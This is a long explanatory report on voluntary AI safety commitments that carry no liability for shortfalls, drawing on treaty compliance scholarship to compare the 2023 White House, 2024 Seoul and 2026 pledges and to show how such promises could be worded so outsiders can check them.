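# Checkable voluntary AI safety commitments without liability for shortfalls

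## What a voluntary commitment without liability is

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have made public safety promises that no law required. They have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft, publish reports about them and, most recently, bring in outside auditors. A company that breaks such a promise owes no fine or damages for the breach. Outsiders may still be able to tell that it broke the promise, but only if the promise is worded clearly enough to judge and someone outside the company can see the evidence.

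Suppose one company promises to "invest in safety" and another promises to hire an outside auditor by 31 March, with no penalty for either if it falls short. A year later, the first company could have hired one safety researcher or five hundred and still have kept its promise. The second company's promise can be checked on 1 April, because a copy of a signed contract with an auditor would show that it met the deadline.

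A voluntary commitment is a public promise that its maker had no legal duty to make. A shortfall is the gap between what the maker promised and what it had done by the due date. By this definition, a promise without a due date cannot produce a shortfall, because the maker can always say the work is still under way. Liability for shortfalls is a duty to pay or face another legal penalty for that gap. Liability for false statements is a separate penalty for misreporting what one did, and a company can face it whether or not it kept its promise. A commitment is checkable when its wording would let an outsider with stated evidence decide whether the maker kept it.

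International law has long included promises with and without liability, and comparing them shows what the second kind lacks. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Concept of Legalization* that a state that breaches a binding treaty is legally responsible, whether or not any official intended the breach. If the breach injured another state, the offender must make reparation by restoring the earlier position if it can, and otherwise by paying for material harm or apologising. When states have expressly made an instrument non-binding, they cannot invoke legal responsibility or claim reparation under it. They can still complain, argue about what the text required and use political remedies. Critics of an AI company that misses its own target are in much the same position.

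### Legal force, precision and monitoring

A voluntary commitment can still be precise and supervised, and scholars of treaties treat these properties separately. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguished an agreement's legality, substance and structure. Legality is whether the parties meant to bind themselves in law; he calls binding agreements contracts and non-binding ones pledges. Substance is how much the agreement demands, which ranges from deep changes of policy to what the parties already do. Structure is the set of provisions for monitoring the parties and dealing with those that fall behind, and some agreements have no such provisions.

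A legally binding agreement does not necessarily include a procedure for resolving disputes about compliance. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half contain a provision for resolving disputes, and among the environmental treaties the share is below a third.

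A checkable promise can also be undemanding. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that this baseline came before the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia had already made huge reductions when it took on its target. An outsider could easily check whether Russia met the target but would learn very little from the result. The promise to hire an auditor can be undemanding in the same way, because a company that already employs one gives up nothing by making it.

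Abbott and colleagues instead distinguished obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the other two. When they coded each dimension as high or low, they found examples of all eight combinations.

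| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Early competition law of the European Economic Community |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the UN plan for sustainable development (1992) |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
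| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank; specialised UN agencies |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975); technical standards |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; balance of power |

AI companies' voluntary commitments belong in the four rows where obligation is low, which differ considerably from one another. Agenda 21 set out elaborate norms on many subjects and was carried out by UN agencies, though rather weak ones, but its drafters clearly did not intend it to be binding. By contrast, the labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement legally bound its parties to "provide for high labor standards", which is similar to a commitment to "invest in safety". The lowest grade on Abbott and colleagues' scale of precision is wording that makes it impossible to determine whether conduct complies. "Invest in safety" falls in that grade, and would even if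 a legislature enacted it word for word.

This independence has limits in practice. Where obligation is low, the table shows delegation as "moderate" at most, because states almost never give a court or similar body authority over promises that do not bind them. The authority they do delegate is administrative or operational. Vagueness and weak legal force also tend to occur together. According to the US State Department's manual, which the same paper cites, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not intend to be bound.

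Scholars disagree about whether legal force comes in degrees. Abbott and his co-authors think it does, and they place hortatory clauses and escape clauses between a firm duty and no duty. Raustiala treats substance and structure as matters of degree but legality as a different kind of category, and he is wary of "soft law", the usual name for the supposed middle ground. Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, report that scholars disagree about whether soft law is a coherent category. This debate matters little for promises that AI companies themselves describe as voluntary.

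A second disagreement, over precision, matters much more. Raustiala leaves precision out of his scheme because he argues that a precise rule is not better in itself and that the importance of precision depends on how review works, especially where an institution later fills in a loose standard. Abbott and his colleagues concede part of this. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. US antitrust law also works with a loose ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", because courts and agencies have spent decades giving the phrase a meaning. But Abbott and his colleagues observe that where institutions are thin, the actors whose conduct a vague norm should govern are usually the ones who interpret it.

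An AI company interpreting its own promise is a clear example of this. The company can avoid the problem by writing the promise so exactly that little remains to interpret, or by having somebody else interpret it. These options are partly substitutes. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision, though a mark of high legalisation, may indicate a low level of delegation. In 1998, the United States pressed for clear, precise and specific definitions of each offence because it wanted to avoid giving the planned International Criminal Court broad authority.

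### Objectives, reports and surveillance

Agreed objectives, periodic reports and external surveillance can give a promise content that outsiders can check, even without liability. Each serves a purpose that the other two cannot.

An agreed objective is the action or result that the parties have jointly said they will pursue, with its scope and date. Unless it is set in advance, a company can choose after the fact which of its activities to present as keeping its promise, and even an examiner with full access could describe what the company did but not say whether it was enough. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, a set of eight promises by AI companies, contain both specific and vague objectives, sometimes within one item. The third item first promises to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The explanation beneath it makes a narrower promise, that companies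 will limit access to the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that define a model) to people whose job function requires it. An inspector could check the narrower promise against access records and job descriptions, but no records would show whether a company had kept the broader one.

A periodic report is an account of performance against the objectives, due at fixed intervals and in a fixed form. Most facts about what happens inside an AI company are at first known only to the company, and periodic reports disclose them without anyone having to ask. The fixed form lets readers compare one year with the next and one company with another. Because the dates are fixed, anyone can see that a company has missed a report, even without inside access. The sixth White House commitment comes close to periodic reporting. Companies promise to publish reports on all new significant public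 releases of models within the commitment's scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But these reports are due when a company releases a model, not at fixed intervals, so the company controls the timing and need not report on models it uses only internally. It may also withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible, and the text doesn't provide for anyone outside the company to judge when that is so.

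External surveillance is the regular examination of a party's conduct by people it does not control. It is useful because a company's own report comes from the party with the most to lose by candour, and even when an objective is exact, someone has to check whether it was met. Outside examiners provide a second account of the facts and can interpret ambiguous words independently. They need not have any power to punish. Abbott and colleagues rank recommendations with confidential monitoring low on their scale of delegation, monitoring with publicity a step higher, and binding regulation with central enforcement at the top. They note that many international organisations monitor states and publish what they find, which creates an implicit sanction for any state that wishes to look trustworthy. In the White House commitments, companies promise to draw on independent experts in red-teaming, the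 practice of attacking a model to find its flaws. But those experts examine models, and the text gives nobody the job of examining whether the companies keep the eight commitments.

Together, the three elements would move a promise from the table's bottom row towards the Agenda 21 row, with exact content and some outside body to oversee it, but its level of obligation would stay "low".

### The main AI pledges, 2023 to 2026

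- July 2023, the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised internal and external red-teaming, work towards sharing information about risks, protection of unreleased model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, public reports on new models, research on societal risks, and AI systems aimed at problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intend the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

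- May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At a summit in Seoul, the UK government and South Korea secured promises from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, records that the text sets out three outcomes for the companies to achieve. They are to assess the risks of their models throughout the life cycle, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to keep risks within those thresholds. In the extreme case they will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency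 about their approach to safety. One item had a date: each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. More organisations had joined by then, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

- 2025, the companies' own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards; Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. Each company promises what its own document contains. Most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

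- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

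## The arguments for and against leaving liability out

None of the AI pledges since 2023 obliges a company to pay for a shortfall. Companies have an obvious interest in keeping it that way, so the arrangement needs a defence that outsiders could also accept. The usual defence is that liability punishes parties for failures they did not choose, gives them a reason to hide bad results, deters them from joining, and leads those who join to promise less. Most of the evidence on these claims comes from treaties, because governments have written some with penalties and some without.

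### Why parties fall short

A penalty makes most sense against a party that deliberately breaks its promise. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom do this. They traced most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take.

When a commitment is ambiguously worded, a party can defend a range of conduct in good faith. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems required the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. It built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and whether these complied was arguable. Some observers suspected that the Soviet Union was testing how far it could go, but outsiders find it hard to tell such testing from an honest reading of the text.

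Capacity matters because a government often promises things that other people must do. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, it has to change how power stations and drivers behave, which takes laws, regulators, scientists and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their annual consumption of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals it restricts. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Even a capable government needs years to make changes of this size, so a country that is on course can look like a violator halfway through.

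Chayes and Chayes concluded that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. They said that the view that governments tend to comply and the opposite view, that governments keep their word only when it suits them, are both background assumptions that nobody could verify statistically.

Some of these excuses fit AI companies better than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have plenty of money and lawyers. But a company that promises to keep a model's risks below a threshold may need safeguards that nobody has invented yet.

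Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that governments mostly comply with treaties but disputed the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are pointless. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

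Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, which is close to what Raustiala calls substance. Nobody has much reason to cheat on a shallow treaty, so it needs little enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

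Many environmental treaties look shallow. *Enforcing International Law* (Victor, 2000) describes a 1985 protocol that required European countries to cut sulphur dioxide emissions to 30 per cent below 1980 levels within eight years. Several had complied almost as soon as they signed, because they were already regulating the gas to clean up city air. Trade rules demanded more, and Downs and colleagues found many deliberate breaches of them. Governments subsidised their farmers to satisfy domestic interest groups, not because they had misread the rules or lacked the means to follow them. When governments deepened the trade rules in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country that lost a dispute could previously veto both the ruling and any retaliation, but under the World Trade Organization only a unanimous vote against a ruling can stop it.

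Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to measure and compliance was poor. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new ships, which officials could check for in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to monitor. Downs and his co-authors point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Since governments introduced the visible standard and the credible penalty together, the case cannot show that a checkable promise would have worked without the penalty.

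Downs and his colleagues make the stronger case about what compliance rates prove. But they have not shown that enforcement deepens cooperation, because governments that already wanted deep cooperation may have been more willing to accept penalties. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The two explanations can also apply to the same country. According to Victor, Russia brazenly violated the Montreal Protocol and changed course only when given incentives, chiefly large compensation programmes and threats of trade sanctions. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, likewise recommend combining appeals to self-interest with appeals to what is appropriate.

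Some shortfalls by AI companies will be innocent and others will not, but leaving liability out protects the company either way. A narrower remedy would keep the penalty but excuse a company that can show the cause was outside its control, though someone would then have to judge the excuse.

### Candid reports

A company that must pay for a shortfall plausibly has a reason to conceal it, but the treaty record gives this premise little direct support. Chayes and Chayes found that states' reporting was generally disappointing, which they attributed to low priority at home or weak bureaucracies. Where accurate data were essential, as under the Montreal Protocol, the parties and the secretariat worked hard to improve reporting and had some success. Victor adds that most environmental agreements rely on countries' reports about themselves, and that hardly anyone checks the data closely.

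Most of these agreements had no tough penalties and still produced poor reports, so leaving liability out is not enough to get good ones. This evidence does not show whether adding liability would have made the reports worse.

A company that fears bad headlines or nervous investors also has a motive to conceal a missed target, even if it faces no liability for missing it. A legislature can impose liability for false statements without imposing it for shortfalls, which would preserve most of the candour that leaving liability out is meant to protect. Candour is therefore a good reason to make penalties for missing a target lighter than penalties for lying about it, but a weaker reason to have no penalties at all.

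### Joining and leaving

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relied heavily on the argument that penalties discourage countries from joining. Each country sets its own emissions target, and a committee helps countries comply but cannot penalise them for missing their targets. Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley, in *The Paris Agreement Compliance Mechanism*, report that most parties thought sanctions would reduce participation and so encourage free riding, though some had pressed for strong rules with sanctions. Victor found a similar fear behind the Montreal Protocol's procedure for handling breaches. Governments designed it after they had settled most of the commitments, and those afraid of strong enforcement would accept only a soft version.

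This is evidence of what governments said and accepted in negotiations. A government that expects to miss its target has the most reason to insist that it would not join an agreement with penalties, and other parties cannot easily tell whether it is bluffing.

Wide membership may also make commitments shallower. Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that this smaller group can set and enforce a higher standard. Chayes and Chayes describe the opposite strategy, in which parties start with low obligations and raise them later, as the ozone treaties did. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. Downs and his co-authors say they do not know whether states must choose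 between depth and wide membership.

The premise also leaves out parties that liability would attract. A company may accept a costly safeguard only if its rivals accept it too, and it has more reason to trust them if they would be liable for backing out. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so it matters a great deal if one of them stays out, or joins and then does nothing.

Kyoto is the hard case because its parties did penalise missed targets. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) created a committee with two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warning. The enforcement branch decided whether an industrialised country had missed its target, and the country could contest the finding in writing and at a hearing. A country that exceeded its emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012 would lose 1.3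 times the excess from its next allowance, so emitting 100 million tonnes too much would reduce the next allowance by 130 million tonnes.

The rule had a large gap because a country with no target for the next period had no allowance to lose. Japan, New Zealand and Russia all stayed in the treaty without taking a second target. The 2005 text also left open whether the parties would amend the treaty to include the procedures.

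Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to bring its emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that it would withdraw, the first country to do so according to JURIST's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto protocol on climate change* (2011). China Daily (2011) reports that Canada would have been legally bound to pay about $14 billion in penalties if it had not given notice by the end of the year. On this account, liability led a country that had already joined to leave.

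Other reports describe the money differently. A *Globe and Mail* story summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011) gives $14 billion as the cost of buying carbon credits abroad because Canada was so far behind. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), relaying the BBC, gives $13.6 billion as the cost of meeting Canada's obligations. If these reports are right, the money was the cost of keeping the commitment, and Canada would have saved it by leaving even if the treaty had contained no penalty.

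Kent also justified the decision by saying that it formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement Kyoto, as IISD (2011) reported. He objected that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. He called for a new agreement with "legally binding commitments for all major emitters", which suggests that he had no general objection to binding promises.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, after the parties had drafted the compliance rules, so its later exit is poor evidence that penalties deter countries from joining. It is better evidence that penalties cannot keep a party in an agreement when leaving is easier than complying. This problem would be worse for voluntary AI commitments, because a company can usually withdraw one by announcing it.

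Kyoto's penalty did not ensure that every target was demanding, either. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (2013) describes a large surplus of unused emission permits from the first period, which the parties had to deal with at the end of 2012.

### How a penalty changes the size of a promise

A party that is liable for falling short has a reason to promise less. This report illustrates how much less with a small model that uses invented numbers. In the model, a party promises to reach a level *t* of some result. It gains *b* for each unit it promises, perhaps in praise or avoided regulation, and expects to lose *k* for each unit of shortfall. The result is uncertain, and F(*t*) is the chance that it falls below *t*.

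Promising one more unit gains the party *b* for certain. It costs the party *k* only if the result falls below the promise *t*, which has probability F(*t*), so the expected cost is *k* × F(*t*). The party raises its promise until the expected cost equals the gain, at F(*t*) = *b*/*k*. The table assumes that results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Expected loss per unit of shortfall | Promise | Chance of missing it | Average shortfall |
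|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10*b* | about 87 | 10% | about 0.5 |
| *k* = 2*b* | 100 | 50% | about 4 |
| *k* = 1.25*b* | about 108 | 80% | about 9.5 |
| *k* = *b* or less | no limit | approaches 100% | no limit |

Heavier penalties do lower the promise, as the argument assumes, but the average result is 100 in every row. The party that promises 87 keeps its word nine times in ten and the party that promises 108 keeps it once in five, though their average results are the same. Compliance rates can therefore mislead in the way Downs and his co-authors warned. The higher promise is no better for the public, because the party that makes it expects to miss it.

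The loss *k* can include damage to a company's reputation as well as any legal penalty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the expectation of punishment helped secure compliance with some US-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. Removing liability therefore reduces *k*, but not necessarily to zero. But if outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise, *k* may well fall below *b*, and the company can then gain by promising ever more.

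A penalty also lowers the promise more when the result is more uncertain. With *k* = 10*b*, doubling the standard deviation to 20 lowers the promise to about 74, while reducing the standard deviation to 1 raises the promise to about 99. Liability therefore does little to shrink promises about things a party controls, which is one reason to promise actions instead of results, as the economist Thomas Schelling advised.

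The model's main weakness is that it holds effort fixed, when the usual purpose of a penalty is to make people try harder. Suppose the party can raise its average result by working harder. Each extra unit reduces its expected penalty by *k* times the chance of missing the promise. If someone else sets the promise at 100, that reduction is 5*b* when *k* = 10*b* but only about 0.6*b* when *k* = 1.25*b*, so the heavier penalty gives the party a much stronger reason to work.

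If the party sets its own promise, it chooses one that it has a *b*/*k* chance of missing. An extra unit then saves it exactly *b*, however far *k* rises above *b*. It responds to a heavier penalty by promising less and works no harder. A penalty for missing a target is therefore much more useful when the target comes from negotiation or a regulator than when a company writes it into its own safety framework.

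Parties to a treaty negotiate the penalties as well as the targets. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders keep trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when domestic pressure is strong. Leaders cannot predict when that pressure will come, so even those who favour free trade hesitate to raise the penalties much. AI companies that helped draft their own liability rules would have the same incentive to keep penalties low enough that they could sometimes break their commitments.

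### When leaving liability out is the better choice

The case for leaving out liability is strongest when results depend heavily on events that a party cannot control or predict. Penalties then do the most to make parties promise less, and they often punish those who tried to comply. Leaving out liability also sacrifices little when a party sets its own target or can easily withdraw, because it could avoid a heavier penalty by lowering its target or leaving, rather than by doing more. It also makes sense at an early stage, when the first aim is to bring in the companies that matter, provided that they have agreed how and when to raise their obligations.

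Even then, outsiders must be able to see shortfalls and catch false reports. They must also care enough about a shortfall that the company loses more by missing its promise than it gained by making a bigger one.

Much of this description fits a promise to keep the risks of future models below a threshold, because nobody knows in advance what those models will be able to do. It fits poorly with a promise to hire an outside auditor by 31 March, because the company controls most of what that requires and a penalty would barely change the date it was willing to offer. The main argument left for omitting liability is that the company would otherwise refuse to sign, and outsiders have little evidence of that beyond the company's word. The auditor promise is also much easier to check, so the case for leaving liability out is often weakest for the promises that outsiders can judge best.

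## Writing objectives that can be checked

A company can promise a result, an action or a procedure. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised a result when they agreed to keep their models' risks within set thresholds. Hiring an auditor by 31 March is an action. A procedure governs how a company makes or reviews decisions without fixing what it will decide. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a procedure for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy.

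An outsider can check an action just by finding out what the company did, but checking a result means measuring something, often years later. Procedures are usually easy to check too, but a company can follow one and still make bad decisions, or have an anonymous reporting channel that nobody dares to use.

### Schelling's case for promising actions

Thomas Schelling thought governments should promise actions, because they control what they do. His *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005) compares the Kyoto Protocol with NATO. NATO's members argued over what each would do, such as raising and training troops, buying vehicles and ammunition, and providing land for pipelines and manoeuvres. They wanted to deter a Soviet attack, and although nobody could measure how much deterrence the Dutch or the Norwegians added, anyone could count Dutch troops and weapons.

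Kyoto instead committed governments to a level of emissions a decade or more ahead. Schelling objected that nobody can tell until close to the target date which countries are on course. More importantly, governments did not know which policies would bring their emissions to the promised level. The energy crisis of the 1970s, for example, had been too short to show how much people eventually cut their fuel use when prices rise. A government that promises actions at least knows what it has promised, and its partners can see whether it is doing it. World Trade Organization members likewise promise to limit tariffs and subsidies rather than to import a particular amount.

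NATO took its way of settling commitments from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. The United States divided about the first $5 billion itself, but the recipients had to negotiate the later shares. Each government submitted detailed forecasts of its spending, trade, rationed consumption and need for dollars, which a secretariat put into a common format. Teams of senior officials then cross-examined one another, knowing that more aid for one country meant less for the rest. They never found a formula, but they came close enough to agreement for two people to propose a division, and the governments promptly accepted it. NATO used the same process in 1951–52 to divide military burdens. Schelling reports that its members took on heavy commitments and generally met them, although the only sanction was diplomatic argument.

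American money may explain much of this success. The United States was paying for the aid and insisted on an agreement, and Schelling admits that climate negotiators have no such "angel". AI companies have no common funder either. Their rivals know enough to spot an inflated claim, but the companies don't have to show those rivals their internal records.

The main objection to promising actions is that a party can complete all of them while the danger remains. The NATO example cannot answer this objection, because if nobody could measure deterrence, nobody could show that the promised troops produced it. The tanker rules provide firmer evidence. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) notes that ships continued to deliberately discharge oil above the permitted limits despite near-perfect compliance on separate ballast tanks. The tanks may still have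 prevented a great deal of pollution, but counting them would have overstated the rules' success.

An AI company could similarly commission every test it had promised and then release a dangerous model that passed them all. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's 2026 safety framework, describes a milder problem inside the company. He recalls that Anthropic's drive for stronger security concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats.

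A company that promises a result rather than an action cannot excuse missing it by pointing to how much it did, and it can choose the cheapest way to reach it. But somebody must be able to measure the result. If nobody can, promising an action is usually better, provided that the company also publishes whatever measurements exist so that critics can see when the action is not working.

### The parts of a checkable objective

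Some promises to act, such as "invest in safety," can't be checked. A fully specified objective has seven parts, which the table lists for the promise to hire an auditor.

| Part | What it settles | The auditor promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must perform | The parent company, on behalf of all its subsidiaries |
| Action or measure | What the actor must do, or what figure it must reach | Sign a contract for an audit of whether it follows its safety framework |
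| Scope | Which models, sites or activities count | Every model in use, including those used only by staff |
| Baseline | The starting point | No such contract in force on 1 January |
| Date | When performance is due | 31 March |
| Evidence | What would show that the promise was kept | The signed contract, with prices removed |
| Decider | Who rules on a disputed case | A named outside body |

Some promises can omit one or two of these. Checking whether a company published a report on 1 May requires no baseline. The auditor promise does need one, because otherwise the company could count a contract it already had.

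The last two parts matter most when a company has something to hide. If the promise does not mention the contract, the company can refuse to show the contract because it is confidential, and outsiders cannot call the refusal a breach. If the promise does not say who decides, the company will interpret it for itself.

### Four kinds of evidence

Who can check a promise depends largely on the kind of evidence it calls for. Anyone can check a promise to publish something, because the evidence is a public document. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the original July text of the eight commitments, includes a promise in its sixth clause to publish reports about new models. A reader can see whether a report exists and covers the subjects listed, but not whether the company left out an embarrassing test.

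Checking other promises, such as the third clause's limit on access to unreleased weights, depends on internal records. The company controls both the access records and the job descriptions, so an inspector should take the list of accounts from the live system rather than from an extract the company has prepared.

Direct observation is more useful for the first clause, under which companies use independent experts to attack their models. Invoices would prove that a company paid the experts. An observer could also see whether the experts received the finished model or an early version, and whether they ran out of time. But observers are expensive, and they see only what happens while they are in the room.

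Technical measurement suits the fifth clause, in which companies promise to mark the audio and images their systems generate and to provide tools that detect them. An outsider could generate 1,000 images, crop and compress them as people do before posting them online, and measure the percentage that the company's detector recognises. The outsider would need only what the company offers the public.

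The clause commits companies only to "robust" mechanisms and sets no success rate, so nobody could say whether 93 per cent was enough. It also covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its marking system. It sets no deadline for that development, so a company that never finished would never have to mark anything.

### Three clauses from 2023 and a redraft

The table applies the seven parts to passages from the July text on rewards for reporting flaws, red-teaming and research on societal risks.

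| Part | Clause 4: "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Clause 1: "internal and external red-teaming" | Clause 7: "empowering trust and safety teams" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company | Each company, with "independent" experts it chooses | Each company |
| Action or measure | Set up a scheme, or add AI systems to an existing one | Test in five named areas, to no stated depth | Unclear |
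| Scope | Systems covered by the general scope clause | Major public releases covered by the general scope clause | None |
| Baseline | None | None | None |
| Date | None | None, though the introduction speaks of testing before release | None |
| Evidence | Not named, but a public web page would do | A description of the company's procedures in its public reports | Not named |
| Decider | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

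Clause 4 comes closest to passing. An outsider can easily find out whether a company runs a reward scheme that covers its AI systems, although a single prize of $10 would satisfy the wording. Companies make the promise in clause 7 only "generally", so no fact about a company could settle whether it had kept that promise.

Clause 1 lies between these two. It lists areas to test, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, but companies promise only to give them "significant attention". The drafters describe the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which is a good reason to leave open which tests a company should run, but not to leave out who runs them, when, and how anyone else would know.

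A checkable version of the promise about outside testers might read as follows.

> Before the company first releases a model to the public, at least two outside organisations will test the version it intends to release. Each will have at least 20 working days to test whether the model can help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or self-replicate. The company may not own a testing organisation or provide more than 10 per cent of that organisation's income. Within 30 days of release, the company will publish the organisations' names, the dates and access it gave them, the same details for its previous model, and an unedited statement from each organisation on whether it received what this promise requires. If anyone disputes the company's account, a named outside body will examine the contracts and access logs and settle the dispute.

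The numbers are placeholders for the parties to negotiate, and the parties would probably want to exempt minor updates. In most years, the outside body could use the testers' public statements to check whether the company had met the objective. It would need the company's internal records only in a dispute.

A company could still keep this promise and release a model that both testers considered dangerous. The drafters could add a procedure that leaves the company free to release the model but requires it to publish its answer to every serious finding first.

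Exact wording also has a drawback. According to Karnofsky, staff who think a required safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. Under the redraft, a company might end the tests on the twentieth day while the testers were still finding flaws.

### Which models a promise covers

The scope clause of the July text limits most of the promises above. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models as examples of that frontier. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the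 promises would apply only to the next generation of models, which would exempt every model then on the market.

The clause gives no method for comparing the power of two models, one of which may be better at biology and the other at writing code. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each new release. The White House text of September 2023 instead uses as its baseline the "current most advanced model" of the company making the promise.

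These readings can cover very different sets of models. Suppose we could measure power on a single scale, and that in July 2023 company A had the most powerful released model, which scored 100, while company B's most powerful released model scored 80. The table shows which of their next four releases each reading would cover. It takes "current" in the September text to mean on the day of release.

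| Release, in order | July text, frontier fixed in 2023 | July text, frontier moves | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases a model at 120 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B releases a model at 115 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| B releases a cheaper model at 110 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A releases a model at 130 but keeps one at 140 for its staff | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

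If the frontier moves, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to test or report on its models, although they may be almost as dangerous as the leader's. The September baseline solves that problem but exempts anything weaker than a model the company has already produced, even if it never released that model. Fixing the frontier in 2023 covers all four releases, but as the industry passes the 2023 level, it also covers more and more models that are too weak by later standards to worry anyone.

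Drafters could avoid most of these disputes by listing the covered models by name, or by covering every model whose training used more than a stated amount of computing. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's danger, but two people with the same company records should agree on whether the model is covered.

### If-then commitments

A company can also make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have a stated safeguard in place if a model turns out to have a stated capability. If the safeguard is not ready, the company delays releasing or developing the model. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the idea with an example about weapons of mass destruction.

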